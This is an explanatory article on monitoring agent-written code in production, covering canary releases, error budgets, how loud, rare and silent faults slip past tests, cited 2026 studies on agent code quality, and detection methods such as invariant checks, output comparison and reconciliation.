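# Monitoring agent-written code in production when checks before release have failed

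## How software is released, and why faults get through

Monitoring in production means watching software while real users depend on it, to find and undo the faults that earlier checks missed. Companies with large online services have worked this way for two decades or more. They give a new version to a few users before the rest, set alarms on error rates, keep a quick way back to the old version, and write up what happened when something breaks. They developed these practices when people wrote the code. Much of the code that reaches production now is agent-written, meaning that an AI agent planned, wrote and submitted it, with or without human review.

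EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the code-hosting site GitHub counted 110 million pull requests (proposals to merge new work into a project) in September 2026 that began with an agent's draft. These made up more than 40% of all pull requests that month, up from 17% in March. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July. On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47% of their work code in full.

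Production incidents tend to follow a change, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A change is anything a team releases to production that alters how the software behaves, including code, configuration, data files and database structure. Pushes of new code or configuration trigger most incidents at Google, according to *Canarying Releases*, a Google chapter on how the company puts new versions into service.

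### A shop's order service

Suppose an online shop's order service, the program behind its basket and checkout pages, handles 200 requests a second, or 17.28 million a day. One request in 100 places an order, or 172,800 a day. The rest do things like look up prices and update baskets. The shop's service level objective, its stated target for the service, is that 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days.

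The service receives 518.4 million requests in 30 days, so the objective allows 518,400 of them to fail. Engineers call this allowance the error budget. Even when the code is fine, ordinary trouble such as dropped connections causes 0.02% of requests to fail, which is 3,456 a day and 103,680 over the period. That leaves 414,720 failures in the budget for bad releases.

The shop released about 20 changes a day when people wrote them. Now that agents write them, it releases 120 a day, or one every 12 minutes around the clock.

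### From a ticket to full traffic

One of the day's 120 changes starts as a ticket for a 10% discount on every basket worth $50 or more. The agent reads the ticket and the existing pricing code, edits that code, writes tests for the new rule and runs them until they pass. Its instructions, context, tool calls and outputs make up the agent trace, which may be the only record of why the code was written as it was. The agent then opens a pull request.

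The change must pass the pre-deployment checks before release. A person or another agent reviews it, though some projects have no reviewer. An automatic run repeats all the tests, including the agent's new ones. Static analysis scans the code for known kinds of mistake without running it, and the build turns the source into a package that servers can run. Google wants builds to be reproducible, so that last week's source still produces the same package this week. This helps a team that needs to restore last week's version quickly.

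Once the change passes the checks, the shop sends 5% of its production traffic to servers running the new version. This limited and temporary release is the canary, and the part of the service still running the old version is the control. The shop compares the two on runtime signals, which can be anything it measures while the software runs, such as errors, delays, memory use, network calls, or business totals like orders per minute. It needs the control because these signals also change for reasons unrelated to the release. Google advises against judging a new version by how the old one did at an earlier time, since customers behave differently on working days and weekends, and that difference can hide the effect of the change.

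If canary and control look alike, the release widens in stages, perhaps to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. The time the team spends watching a change at one stage before moving it to the next is called the soak time. The shop may also have put the discount behind a feature flag, a switch in the code that turns a behavior on or off without a new release. The new code can then be on every server with the discount off, and the shop can later turn it on for a few customers at a time.

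When the canary shows problems, the team usually rolls back, which means returning the running system to an earlier version. The alternative is to fix forward, which means repairing the fault with a new change. A team that can't roll back has to find the defect and write the patch while customers keep hitting the errors. After a serious incident, the team writes a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for the conditions that allowed the incident and does not punish individuals.

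### Three faults

Suppose now that three of the shop's changes carry faults, and that each fault has passed every pre-deployment check.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Per day at full traffic | Share of the 30-day error budget it would use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 20% of requests fail | 3,456,000 failed requests | 200 times the budget |
| Rare | 1 request in 10,000 fails | 1,728 failed requests | 10% |
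| Silent | 2% of orders get a wrong discount, with no error | 3,456 wrongly priced orders | none |

At full traffic, the loud fault causes 40 failures a second and uses up the 414,720 spare failures in a little under three hours. Google uses the same failure rate to show the benefit of a canary. If a fault that breaks 20% of requests reaches only 5% of traffic, it raises the error rate of the whole service by one percentage point. For the shop, that is two failures a second, and the spare failures would last more than two days.

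The rare fault raises the error rate from 0.02% to 0.03%. Background errors and the fault together use 30% of the error budget. The shop would therefore keep meeting its objective for as long as the fault remained, even though a customer encounters the fault every 50 seconds.

A silent fault gives wrong results without errors, crashes or delays. The shop's silent fault affects an order every 25 seconds, twice as often as the rare fault causes a failure. But each of those requests returns a success code, so none of them counts against the error budget, which is based on failed requests.

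### Why the checks let them through

A change can pass its tests and still break one request in five, most easily when the test environment differs from production. Suppose the change adds code that reads a new setting, and one request in five needs that setting. If the setting exists on the test servers but nobody has added it in production, the tests pass and those requests fail.

Google accepts that test environments never quite match production and that some defects will always reach it. Artificial traffic reduces the difference and can run most of the code, but it is poor at reproducing the states of a live system, including its caches, cookies and half-finished sessions. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load. Some paths are also too dangerous to test. For example, artificial orders sent to a billing system could charge real customers.

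Rare faults get through because tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a shop's new code fails when a postcode ends with a stray space, which happens in about one request in 10,000. If the shop replayed 1,000 randomly chosen real requests before each release, it would miss this fault about nine times out of ten. It would have to replay about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of catching it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write many versions of a missile-launch decision routine from a classic 1986 study. They kept the 48 versions that passed all of 200 random tests, then ran each on a million further inputs. The average version failed on 387 of them, or about one in 2,600. A set of 200 random tests will usually miss a fault that rare.

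Ordinary test suites check chosen cases instead of random ones, which helps where the tests run the new code, but often they don't. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agents' new code ran during testing, in merged pull requests from projects that could be built. The tests already in the project ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. The agents' own tests raised coverage on average, but most pull requests that included tests showed no gain. In Python, this was usually because the agent's new tests ran code other than the lines it had just added.

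Error handling was tested least. The tests never ran 81% of the new Python lines inside blocks that catch errors. The Java figure was 86%, though from only 43 lines. One would expect to find dormant faults in this code, which do nothing until a rare condition triggers them. For example, the code that handles a payment provider not responding may sit in the order service for a year before it first runs.

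A test can also run a line of code without checking what it did. A test without an oracle, the part that decides whether the result is right, passes as long as nothing crashes. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes agents made to test files and found weak or no explicit oracles in 80.2% of them.

Thin testing looks like an older problem that agent-written code shares, at least in Java. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects, with and without detectable agent involvement. Those with agent involvement added tests more often, and the added tests more often had an oracle. In the 95 projects that would build, the study detected no difference in how well tests covered the production changes.

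The silent fault is in the discount change from the ticket. In the ticket, $50 meant the price of the goods, but the agent took it to include delivery, so a customer with $47 of goods and $5 of postage gets a discount that the shop never intended. This affects one order in 50. The agent also wrote a test that checks for this discount on such a basket, and the test passes. More tests from the same agent would probably pass too, because the agent misunderstood the task.

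Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked 11 language models to write tests for 318 Java methods with known real bugs, giving the models the faulty version in one run and the repaired version in another. They called a test "misguided" if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the repaired code, which means it treated the buggy behaviour as correct. When the models were given the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests were misguided, compared with 0.46% when they were given the repaired code. The share of tests that would have exposed the bug was 2.98% with the faulty code and 8.51% with the repaired code.

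These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But it isn't clear that more capable models would fix the problem, because the models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. Giving the models a written description of what the method should do, instead of the code, helped somewhat. Misguided tests fell to 2.69% and useful ones rose to 4.50%. This helps when code departs from its purpose, but less when the code's author has misunderstood that purpose, since the description may contain the same misunderstanding.

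*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that corrected test suites from language models found at most about 30% of the faults in model-written programs, even when the models were given both a specification and inputs that trigger the faults.

### What changes when agents are the authors

These gaps all existed before agents wrote code, but agents alter the number of changes, how well any person understands each one, and how often the same mistake appears in several places.

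Releasing more changes lets more faults through, even if the fault rate stays the same. Suppose one change in 100 carries a fault past every check, leaving aside whether an agent's changes are more or less likely to be faulty than a person's. A team that releases 20 changes a day then releases such a fault every five days on average. At 120 changes a day, it releases more than one a day. The faulty change also becomes harder to find. Detection latency is the time from a fault reaching production to someone or something recognizing it. If that takes an hour, about five other changes have gone out in the meantime at 120 a day, compared with at most one at 20 a day.

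Understanding suffers as the number of changes grows, because people have limited time to review them. A reviewer who gives each change 20 minutes needs under seven hours for 20 changes and 40 hours for 120, a full day's work for five people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found in data from 718 firms that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), a paper on reliability work at Google, states that human review cannot keep pace with the volume of machine-generated code.

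Some projects no longer have a person review every change an agent writes. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from the more substantial public projects on GitHub and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and private company code may well get more attention. When an unreviewed change fails, the engineer on call may be the first person to read it.

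Ron and colleagues designed their experiment to detect repeated faults. If the 48 versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed together on about 115 of the million inputs, but they did so on 429. The shared failures came from a few families of bugs, which recurred across different agents and programming languages, and many of them traced back to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Human programmers showed the same tendency in 1986. A company that gives most of its tasks to a single agent has less variety than the experiment did, so it should probably expect at least as much overlap. If the agent misreads "$50 or more" in the web checkout, it may misread it the same way in the phone app and the refund calculator, and rolling back the checkout would then leave the other two wrong.

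## What studies show about agent-written code after release

Several studies have followed AI-generated code for months after review. Most found that teams undo it about as often as human-written code, or slightly less often. Managers report much worse results in surveys, where about four in five say that AI-generated code has contributed to a failure in production. A team deciding what to monitor needs to know why the studies and surveys differ, and which faults reach production.

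### Failures and resource use at Google

The largest comparison comes from Google's *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3.52 million changes that engineers submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. It looks most closely at C++, a language programmers use where speed matters. As engineers write code, Google's tools record whether a person or an AI feature produced each piece, so the researchers did not have to guess at authorship. The study pooled agents with simpler tools that complete a line while someone types, so its figures describe AI-generated code in general.

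AI-generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones. Sanitizers, which run a program with extra checks for memory errors and similar mistakes, also flagged them about 1.3 times as often. But engineers reverted them only about 0.9 times as often. A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one in the source code, and teams often make one after rolling back the running system. The simplest reading is that the automatic checks stopped more of the bad changes, which left fewer to undo later. These ratios are per change, and the median AI-generated C++ change had 89 lines while the median human one had 33, so a comparison per line would favor the AI-generated code more.

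Tran and colleagues then tracked functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program, in production. By early 2026, computing use had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level for mostly AI-generated functions and 1.25 times for mostly human-written ones. Memory use had grown to 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively. After less than a year, the AI-generated functions' use relative to its starting level was about 5% higher for computing and 8% higher for memory than that of the human-written functions. Tran and colleagues measured each function's use as a share of its application's total, so a general rise in traffic does not explain the gap.

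One possible cause is that AI-generated C++ contained about twice as many loops and called shared, optimized libraries less often. It also tended to copy data where it could have passed the original, and warnings about this mistake were 1.39 times as common. The study found no clear link between reviewers' effort and whether inefficient code survived.

Growth like this is very hard to see in any single release. Suppose the shop's memory use grows by an extra 8% over a year in which it releases 43,800 changes. If the changes all contribute equally, each adds less than 0.0002%.

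The study is observational. Engineers decided which work to give to AI, so the AI-generated functions may differ from the others in ways that matching on the amount of editing does not account for. Google also sells AI coding tools.

### Reverts and bugs elsewhere

In open-source projects, the share of merged code that is later reverted differs widely between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from public GitHub projects, 33,596 by five agents and 4,027 by people, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

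The pooled revert rate for all five agents is about 8%, well below the human rate. But Codex accounts for three-quarters of the pool, and without it the rate is about 13%. A company therefore can't learn much about its own agent from this average.

Kraishan's way of finding reverts is also rough. He searched the 90 days after each merge for commits (saved sets of edits) that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had messages typical of a revert. This misses repairs that nobody labeled as reverts, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file. Nobody assigned tasks to agents at random, so an agent given easy work will look reliable. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

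*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

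The share of pull requests that a person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing. He and colleagues read the steady share of reverts as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warn that counting reverts misses defects and incidents, and that the company's label may favor safer changes.

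Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked for bugs rather than reverts. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people from popular Python projects. They identified later commits that fixed bugs and traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had introduced them. Agents' pull requests had introduced such bugs slightly less often than people's, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. This method finds only bugs that have already been fixed. The data end in November 2025, when the agents were at most about a year old, so bugs that take a long time to surface are largely missing.

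### Broken compatibility

A change can also break code that it doesn't touch, which programmers call a breaking change. Suppose an agent tidies up the shop's order service and renames "total" to "amount" in the data that the service sends to the warehouse. The agent updates the order service's tests to match, and they pass. But the warehouse program still looks for "total", so it stops shipping orders.

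*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that flags edits of this kind, such as a removed function or an altered parameter. The tool flagged 3.45% of 23,333 changes to individual Python files by agents and 7.40% of 36,991 by people, but the result depended heavily on the task.

| Type of task | Agents' file changes flagged | People's file changes flagged |
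|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents did worse on changes that weren't supposed to alter the code's behavior. One plausible reason is that renaming or removing something safely requires knowing all the code that uses it, and some of that code may be in projects the agent never sees.

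The tool detects edits that could break something, but some of the functions it flagged may have had no other users. People's pull requests were also much larger than agents', with about 36 file changes each compared with about five, so a few very large human pull requests could have shifted the human rates. The pattern across tasks is worth acting on, but the exact percentages probably won't apply to another company.

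### What managers and vendors report

Four surveys found worse results, and each comes from a company that sells products for finding or preventing faults. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports the results of Undo's survey in *AI code causes real world production outages*. A research firm carried out that survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Tarre (2026) reports the results of New Relic's survey in *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production*. The other two are Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* and Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026).

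| Company | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months |
| New Relic | Monitoring software | 200 US technology decision-makers | 82% had a production failure linked to AI-generated code in the past six months; 78% reported more incidents |
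| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% had at least one AI-related production incident |
| Lightrun | Tools for debugging live software | 200 operations and reliability leaders | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |

These surveys record what managers believe about their own companies, and none of them links a particular change to its later failure. New Relic, which sells observability products, reports in *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) that 96% of respondents see an important role for observability.

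Even if every answer is accurate, most companies could report "at least one incident" from agent-written code without agents causing incidents more often than people do. Suppose one change in 1,000 causes an incident, whoever writes it. A company that releases 20 changes a day, half of them written by agents, will release about 1,820 agent-written changes in six months. The chance that at least one of these causes an incident is about 84%, which is close to what Undo and New Relic found. A manager asked about the human-written changes would be just as likely to say yes.

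Single outages are also hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) cited Amazon's March 2026 outages as a sign that large, old systems may gain less from AI coding, but AI's role in those outages is still disputed.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses work records, rather than opinions, from 22,000 developers over about two years. Faros sells a platform that collects such records. The report compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Monthly incidents were 57.9% higher in the high-use quarters, and incidents per merged pull request were 242.7% higher.

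The 57.9% rise in incidents is hard to reconcile with the 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so if the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. The averages may come from different sets of companies, which would explain some of the mismatch. The size of pull requests also grew by 51.3%, so incidents per changed line may not have risen. Faros says it intends to examine this in future editions. It also found that agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests on their own, so the results mostly concern developers who use AI tools and then submit the code themselves.

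DORA, Google's research program on how companies deliver software, reported results between these extremes. It linked AI adoption to both higher throughput and greater instability, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*. Lightrun, citing DORA's 2025 research, puts the rise in instability at almost 10%. DORA also concluded that good engineering practices protect a team from AI's drawbacks. Faros disputes this because, in its data, teams with strong practices deteriorated like the rest. DORA's findings also come from surveys, which cannot link a failure to the change that caused it.

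### Failures per change and failures per month

Much of the apparent conflict between studies of reverts and managers' experience arises because the studies count failures per change, while managers notice failures per month.

Suppose people at the shop used to write 20 changes a day and the shop reverted 2% of them, or two every five days. Its agents now write 120 changes a day, and it reverts 1.8% of them, in line with Google's ratio of 0.9. The failure rate is slightly lower, but the shop now reverts about two changes every day, more than five times as many as before. To keep the number of failures the same, agents' changes would have to fail one-sixth as often as people's, and none of the comparisons found a difference close to that.

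So the surveys and the studies can both be right. But the revert figures don't prove that agent-written code is as good as human-written code, because a change gets reverted only if somebody notices the fault, connects it to that change, and prefers undoing the change to repairing it. The shop's loud fault would meet all these conditions within minutes. The silent discount fault might go unnoticed until an accountant checks the month's orders. If that takes three weeks, 2,520 other changes will have gone out by then, and the team will probably repair the fault with a new change, so the faulty one will never appear in the revert count.

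Developers at the company that doubled its output may have begun to patch more faults instead of reverting the changes that caused them. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while pull requests rose 1.8-fold and pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold. A shift from reverting to patching would produce this pattern, and agents make that shift more likely because they can write patches quickly. However, some of the fixes may have dealt with old defects, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

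A low revert rate may mean that people notice fewer errors. In Undo's survey, leaders said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their engineers fully understood it. An engineer who doesn't know what the code should do is less likely to notice that its output is wrong.

### Who wrote the code?

Comparing agents with people requires knowing which of them wrote each change, and outside companies like Google this is often unknown. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for traces of agents and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to October 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many earlier studies did, would have found 28,154, or 3.3%. Most of the rest could be identified by a note in the commit message. Even the larger figure is a minimum, because some agents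 work under the developer's name and leave almost no trace.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study of 224 organizations that develop AI. In the JetBrains survey, developers estimated that agents had written almost half of their code. The two samples differ, but much agent-written code probably passes as human-written.

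When studies count agent-written changes as human, agents and people look more alike than they are. For example, if 3% of agents' changes and 2% of people's contain a fault, agents are 1.5 times as likely to introduce one. But if agents wrote 30% of the changes in the "human" group, that group's fault rate would be 2.3%, and agents would seem only 1.3 times as likely. The gap would also shrink if agents introduced fewer faults than people. The real differences could therefore be larger than the small ones in the open-source studies, whichever group they favor.

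Studies of agents' pull requests also miss a different kind of work. Kraishan, Ferdous and colleagues, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues all started from AIDev, a collection of these pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus found that a search of pull requests misses 79% of the projects in which commits reveal the use of Claude Code. Agents that submit pull requests appeared to do mostly feature work, while those that commit straight from a programmer's editor appeared to do mostly maintenance. Ferdous and colleagues found that agents broke compatibility more often than people did during maintenance, so their overall rate of 3.45% for agents may well be too low.

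A company can avoid most of these problems by recording authorship when the code is written, as Google does. It could then link each incident to a change and each change to its author. No public study has yet done this at scale for silent faults.

### The faults that deserve most attention

Faults that reach production are a biased sample, because the checks have already removed the kinds they are good at finding. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) studied a 21,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude wrote in full, including the tests. In 14.3% of the steps where Claude generated code, it made a real error that the tests later caught. Claude corrected these errors before committing, so they don't appear in the project's history. Agents make plenty of mistakes that tests can find, which fits Google's pattern of more failed builds and fewer reverts.

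Wrong behavior that passes the tests, like the shop's misread discount, should probably worry a team most. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of 333 bugs in AI-generated code, in which misread requirements and missed corner cases were the most common types. Developers considered these the hardest to find and fix. The models in that analysis were much weaker than today's, but a stronger model can still misread an ambiguous ticket. Reviewers may not catch such faults either, given that 94% of New Relic's respondents rated AI-generated code above human code during review.

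Broken compatibility is easier to notice because something usually stops working, but the team that notices may not be the one that caused it. In the warehouse example, the order service keeps taking orders, so the warehouse's engineers see the failure first and will naturally start by checking their own recent changes. This is a particular risk when agents do a lot of refactoring and upkeep, which managers may consider the safest work to delegate.

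Slow resource growth does the least harm on any given day. A service that needs 8% more memory will usually keep running, and the people who pay for the servers may be the first to complain about the increase. But when thousands of small inefficiencies cause the growth, engineers can't fix it by rolling back a single change.

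## Choosing runtime signals, and what each one catches

Most teams start with error rates and response times because web servers already record them, but the shop's silent discount fault changes neither. It is safer to start from the possible harms. Before release, someone lists the ways the change could hurt customers or the company, along with the runtime signal that would show each one. If a serious harm has no signal, the team delays the release until someone has built one.

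For the discount change, the list might look like this:

- Customers can't check out. Failed requests would show it.
- Checkout becomes slow. Response times would show it.
- Customer data goes to an outside company. The log of outgoing connections would show it.
- Customers pay the wrong price. Nothing the shop measures now would show it.

A wrong price is also the likeliest harm from a change to pricing code, so the shop should hold this release.

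Nobody can write a new list every 12 minutes. The shop could keep one standing list for the order service and extend it only when a change touches something risky, like prices, payments, personal data or deletion. If one change in ten is risky and each extension takes 15 minutes, the extensions will take three hours of work a day.

Google recommends ranking signals by how well they indicate problems users would notice, and judging a canary on the top few, perhaps a dozen at most. Each extra signal needs its own definition of acceptable behavior, and engineers stop trusting a release process that raises false alarms. But users may never notice a data leak, and Google notes that its estimate of a canary's risk doesn't cover leaks. A harm like that needs its own alarm, however low it ranks.

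### Errors, crashes and delay

Failed requests are the quickest signal. The load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers, counts responses with an error code, and the operating system records crashes. The shop has to split these counts by software version because, with a 5% canary, the loud fault adds only one percentage point to the error rate of the whole service but raises the canary's own error rate to 20%. The canary handles 10 requests a second, so two fail every second and the problem is obvious within a minute.

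The rare fault is much harder to detect because it breaks about one canary request every 17 minutes, while dropped connections and similar problems already break about one every eight minutes.

Some error codes are ambiguous. A 404 ("not found") may mean that a customer followed a bad link, or that the new version has stopped serving a page. Google suggests leaving such codes out of the canary's evaluation and using a separate program to request a page that should exist.

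Error counts also miss any error that the code catches and hides. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu built and ran with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In one, an automated tool added a line to eight scripts without the import that line needed. The line failed in all eight, but error-handling code caught the failure, skipped the new validation step and carried on, and every test passed.

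Response times take longer to judge because they vary with load. Teams often watch the slowest 1% of requests as well as the average, since a fault that adds ten seconds to one request in 100 adds only a tenth of a second to the average. Monitoring response times catches problems such as extra database calls and code that waits for a lock. But a fault can also look like an improvement on the graph, for example if an agent's change makes checkout faster by accidentally skipping the stock check.

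### Memory, processor time and cost

The operating system measures each program's memory and processor time, and the cloud provider's bill shows what they cost. These signals can take days or months to reveal a problem. Suppose a new version fails to release 2 kilobytes of memory after each request. A canary server that handles 10 requests a second loses 72 megabytes in an hour, which looks like ordinary variation. If the server has 4 gigabytes to spare, it will crash after a little over two days.

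Frequent releases can hide this memory leak, because each release restarts the program and frees its memory. With a release every 12 minutes, the leak never grows beyond about 14 megabytes. The servers would start crashing the first time the shop stopped releasing for a few days, perhaps before a holiday sale, and the change responsible could be hundreds of releases back.

Google considers processor use a poor signal for a canary because it can rise without affecting users and because other programs on the same machine also raise it. Processor time per request is a better measure. Detecting the slow growth that Tran and colleagues found in AI-generated functions takes months of data as well as the right measure. They saw no notable fall in how efficiently the processors executed instructions, so a team watching only hardware efficiency would have missed the growth.

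### Network connections and data access

To find out whether a program sends data to the wrong place, the shop needs a record of the outside addresses it contacts, the files it opens and the database tables it reads. The network, the operating system and the database can keep this record, so it doesn't depend on the program under suspicion. For example, if the order service is allowed to contact only the payment provider and the warehouse, the first connection to any other address raises an alarm. This would catch, for example, a library that an agent added for convenience and that sends usage data to its maker.

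Data can still leave by a permitted route. Suppose an agent adds a logging line that includes the customer's home address, and the shop already sends its logs to an outside company. No alarm goes off because the connection is on the approved list, so someone would have to scan the contents of the logs for personal data. There is also no alarm if a mix-up shows one customer another's orders, because that data leaves through an ordinary web page.

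### Rules that must always hold

A monitoring program can detect a wrong answer only if it has some statement of the right one. The most direct kind is an invariant, a rule that must hold for every order, which a program checks as real orders come in. For the discount, let G be the price of an order's goods in dollars, without delivery, and let D be the discount on that order. The rule is:

D = 0.10 × G if G ≥ 50

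D = 0 if G < 50

The check allows a cent for rounding. A customer with $47 of goods and $5 of postage should have D = 0, but the new code records D = 4.70, so the check fails, while error rates and latency stay flat. One order in 50 breaks the rule, and a canary with 5% of traffic gets an order every 10 seconds, so the first alarm comes after about eight minutes on average.

Mature software often breaks rules like this. *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examined nine widely used distributed systems (databases and similar programs that run across many machines). On average, 39% of the sampled failures were silent: the system ran normally and reported no error, but did not do what its users had been promised. Developers had assigned 45% of the 109 silent failures analyzed in depth to the two highest severity levels.

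Of the broken promises, 87% appeared in the documentation or settings, and 68% had existed since the system's first stable release. In 73% of cases, the project already had a test that covered the promise, but the tests typically used one setup, and the failures needed a different timing, configuration or combination of requests.

In 40% of cases, the system met its guarantee at first and violated it later. Checking only when an operation finishes would miss those failures. In the shop, an order might have the right discount at checkout, but an overnight job might later recalculate it wrongly, so the price rule should also run on stored orders.

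Checks of this kind can often be simple, since 74% of the violations could be recognized using data from a single component. MongoDB, a database whose developers leave many internal checks on in production, had the smallest share of silent failures, at 20%, though it is only one of nine systems. The drawback is that a failed check may crash the database, so users get an outage instead of a wrong answer.

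Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so the same researchers built Oathkeeper, a tool that derives them from tests. After developers fix a silent failure, they usually add a test for it. Oathkeeper runs that test on both the faulty and the repaired versions and records the events in each run. It finds patterns such as "whenever A happens, B follows", keeps those that hold in the repaired version but not in the faulty one, and checks them in production. It caught six of seven later failures that violated similar guarantees for different reasons, taking 0.91 seconds on average, and it slowed the systems by 1.27%. Depending on the system, between 4% and 12% of the activated rules raised false alarms.

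Oathkeeper can learn only from failures that have already happened. *Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures in Production* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) presents T2C, a tool that derives checks from ordinary tests. A test might create a temporary entry with a fixed name and assert that it disappears when the user's session ends. T2C replaces the fixed name with a variable, so the check applies to every temporary entry in production.

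T2C produced 672 checkers for four systems and caught 15 of 20 real silent failures that the researchers reproduced, in a median of 0.188 seconds. Oathkeeper's method caught five of the 20. Between 0.6% and 3.2% of checker runs raised false alarms, and throughput fell by 4% on average. Developers had written the useful tests an average of 3.9 years before the failures, so the projects already contained the knowledge needed to catch them.

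People wrote the code and tests in both studies, and agents' tests may be a worse source of rules. T2C missed five failures because no test covered the behavior that failed, or because the related test lacked a useful assertion or was too complex to generalize. Most of the agents' test changes that Banik examined had weak oracles or none, which would leave T2C with little to convert. A wrong test is worse than a weak one because T2C could carry its error into a rule. For example, T2C could turn the agent's own discount test into a rule that counts delivery toward the $50, and every wrongly priced order would satisfy that rule.

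### Comparing old and new outputs

The shop can also send a copy of each request to the new version and compare its answer with the one the old version gives the customer. Google calls this teeing. The shop discards the new version's answers after comparing them, so no customer sees a wrong price from it. The old version supplies the expected answer, so for many changes nobody has to write a rule.

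This comparison works best when a change should not affect the output, as in refactoring and routine maintenance. These are also the tasks in which Ferdous and colleagues found that agents made compatibility-breaking edits more often than people did. If an agent renames the "total" field to "amount", the comparison shows a difference on the first copied order.

The discount change is supposed to alter prices, so the comparison is harder to interpret. If 30% of baskets hold at least $50 of goods, the old and new prices differ on 32% of orders, and nearly all of those differences are intended. Someone has to tell the comparison program which ones to expect, which amounts to writing the price rule after all. Once the program excludes the intended differences, the 2% of orders with a wrong discount remain.

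Copied orders must not have effects of their own, such as charging customers twice, so the team has to replace the payment provider with a stand-in. The comparison then no longer covers real payments. Google also warns about anything the two versions share. If they use the same cache, each copied request may find data that the original request has just loaded, which makes the new version look faster than it is. The comparison also misses any fault that exists in both versions.

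### Reconciling totals

Reconciliation compares totals that two systems calculate separately, such as the number of orders the order service took and the number of parcels the warehouse sent. A shop might do this every hour or every night. It would catch the renamed field, because orders would keep coming in while parcels stopped going out.

The shop has to choose the totals carefully. In the example of the wrong discount, the order service records a price of $47.30 and the payment provider charges $47.30, so their totals agree to the cent. To find the fault, the shop must compare the discounts it gave with the discounts it should have given, using code that the agent didn't write:

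gap = (sum of D over all orders) − 0.10 × (sum of G over orders with G ≥ 50)

If every wrong order is like the example, the gap is 3,456 × $4.70, or about $16,200 a day. A graph of total discounts would hardly show it. If 30% of orders qualify and the average correct discount is $9, correct discounts total about $467,000 a day. The wrong discounts add 3.5% to that, and a forecast for a new promotion could easily be off by more than that.

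Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total, so it's better to check every order where the shop can, and to use reconciliation for records in different systems.

### Reports from users

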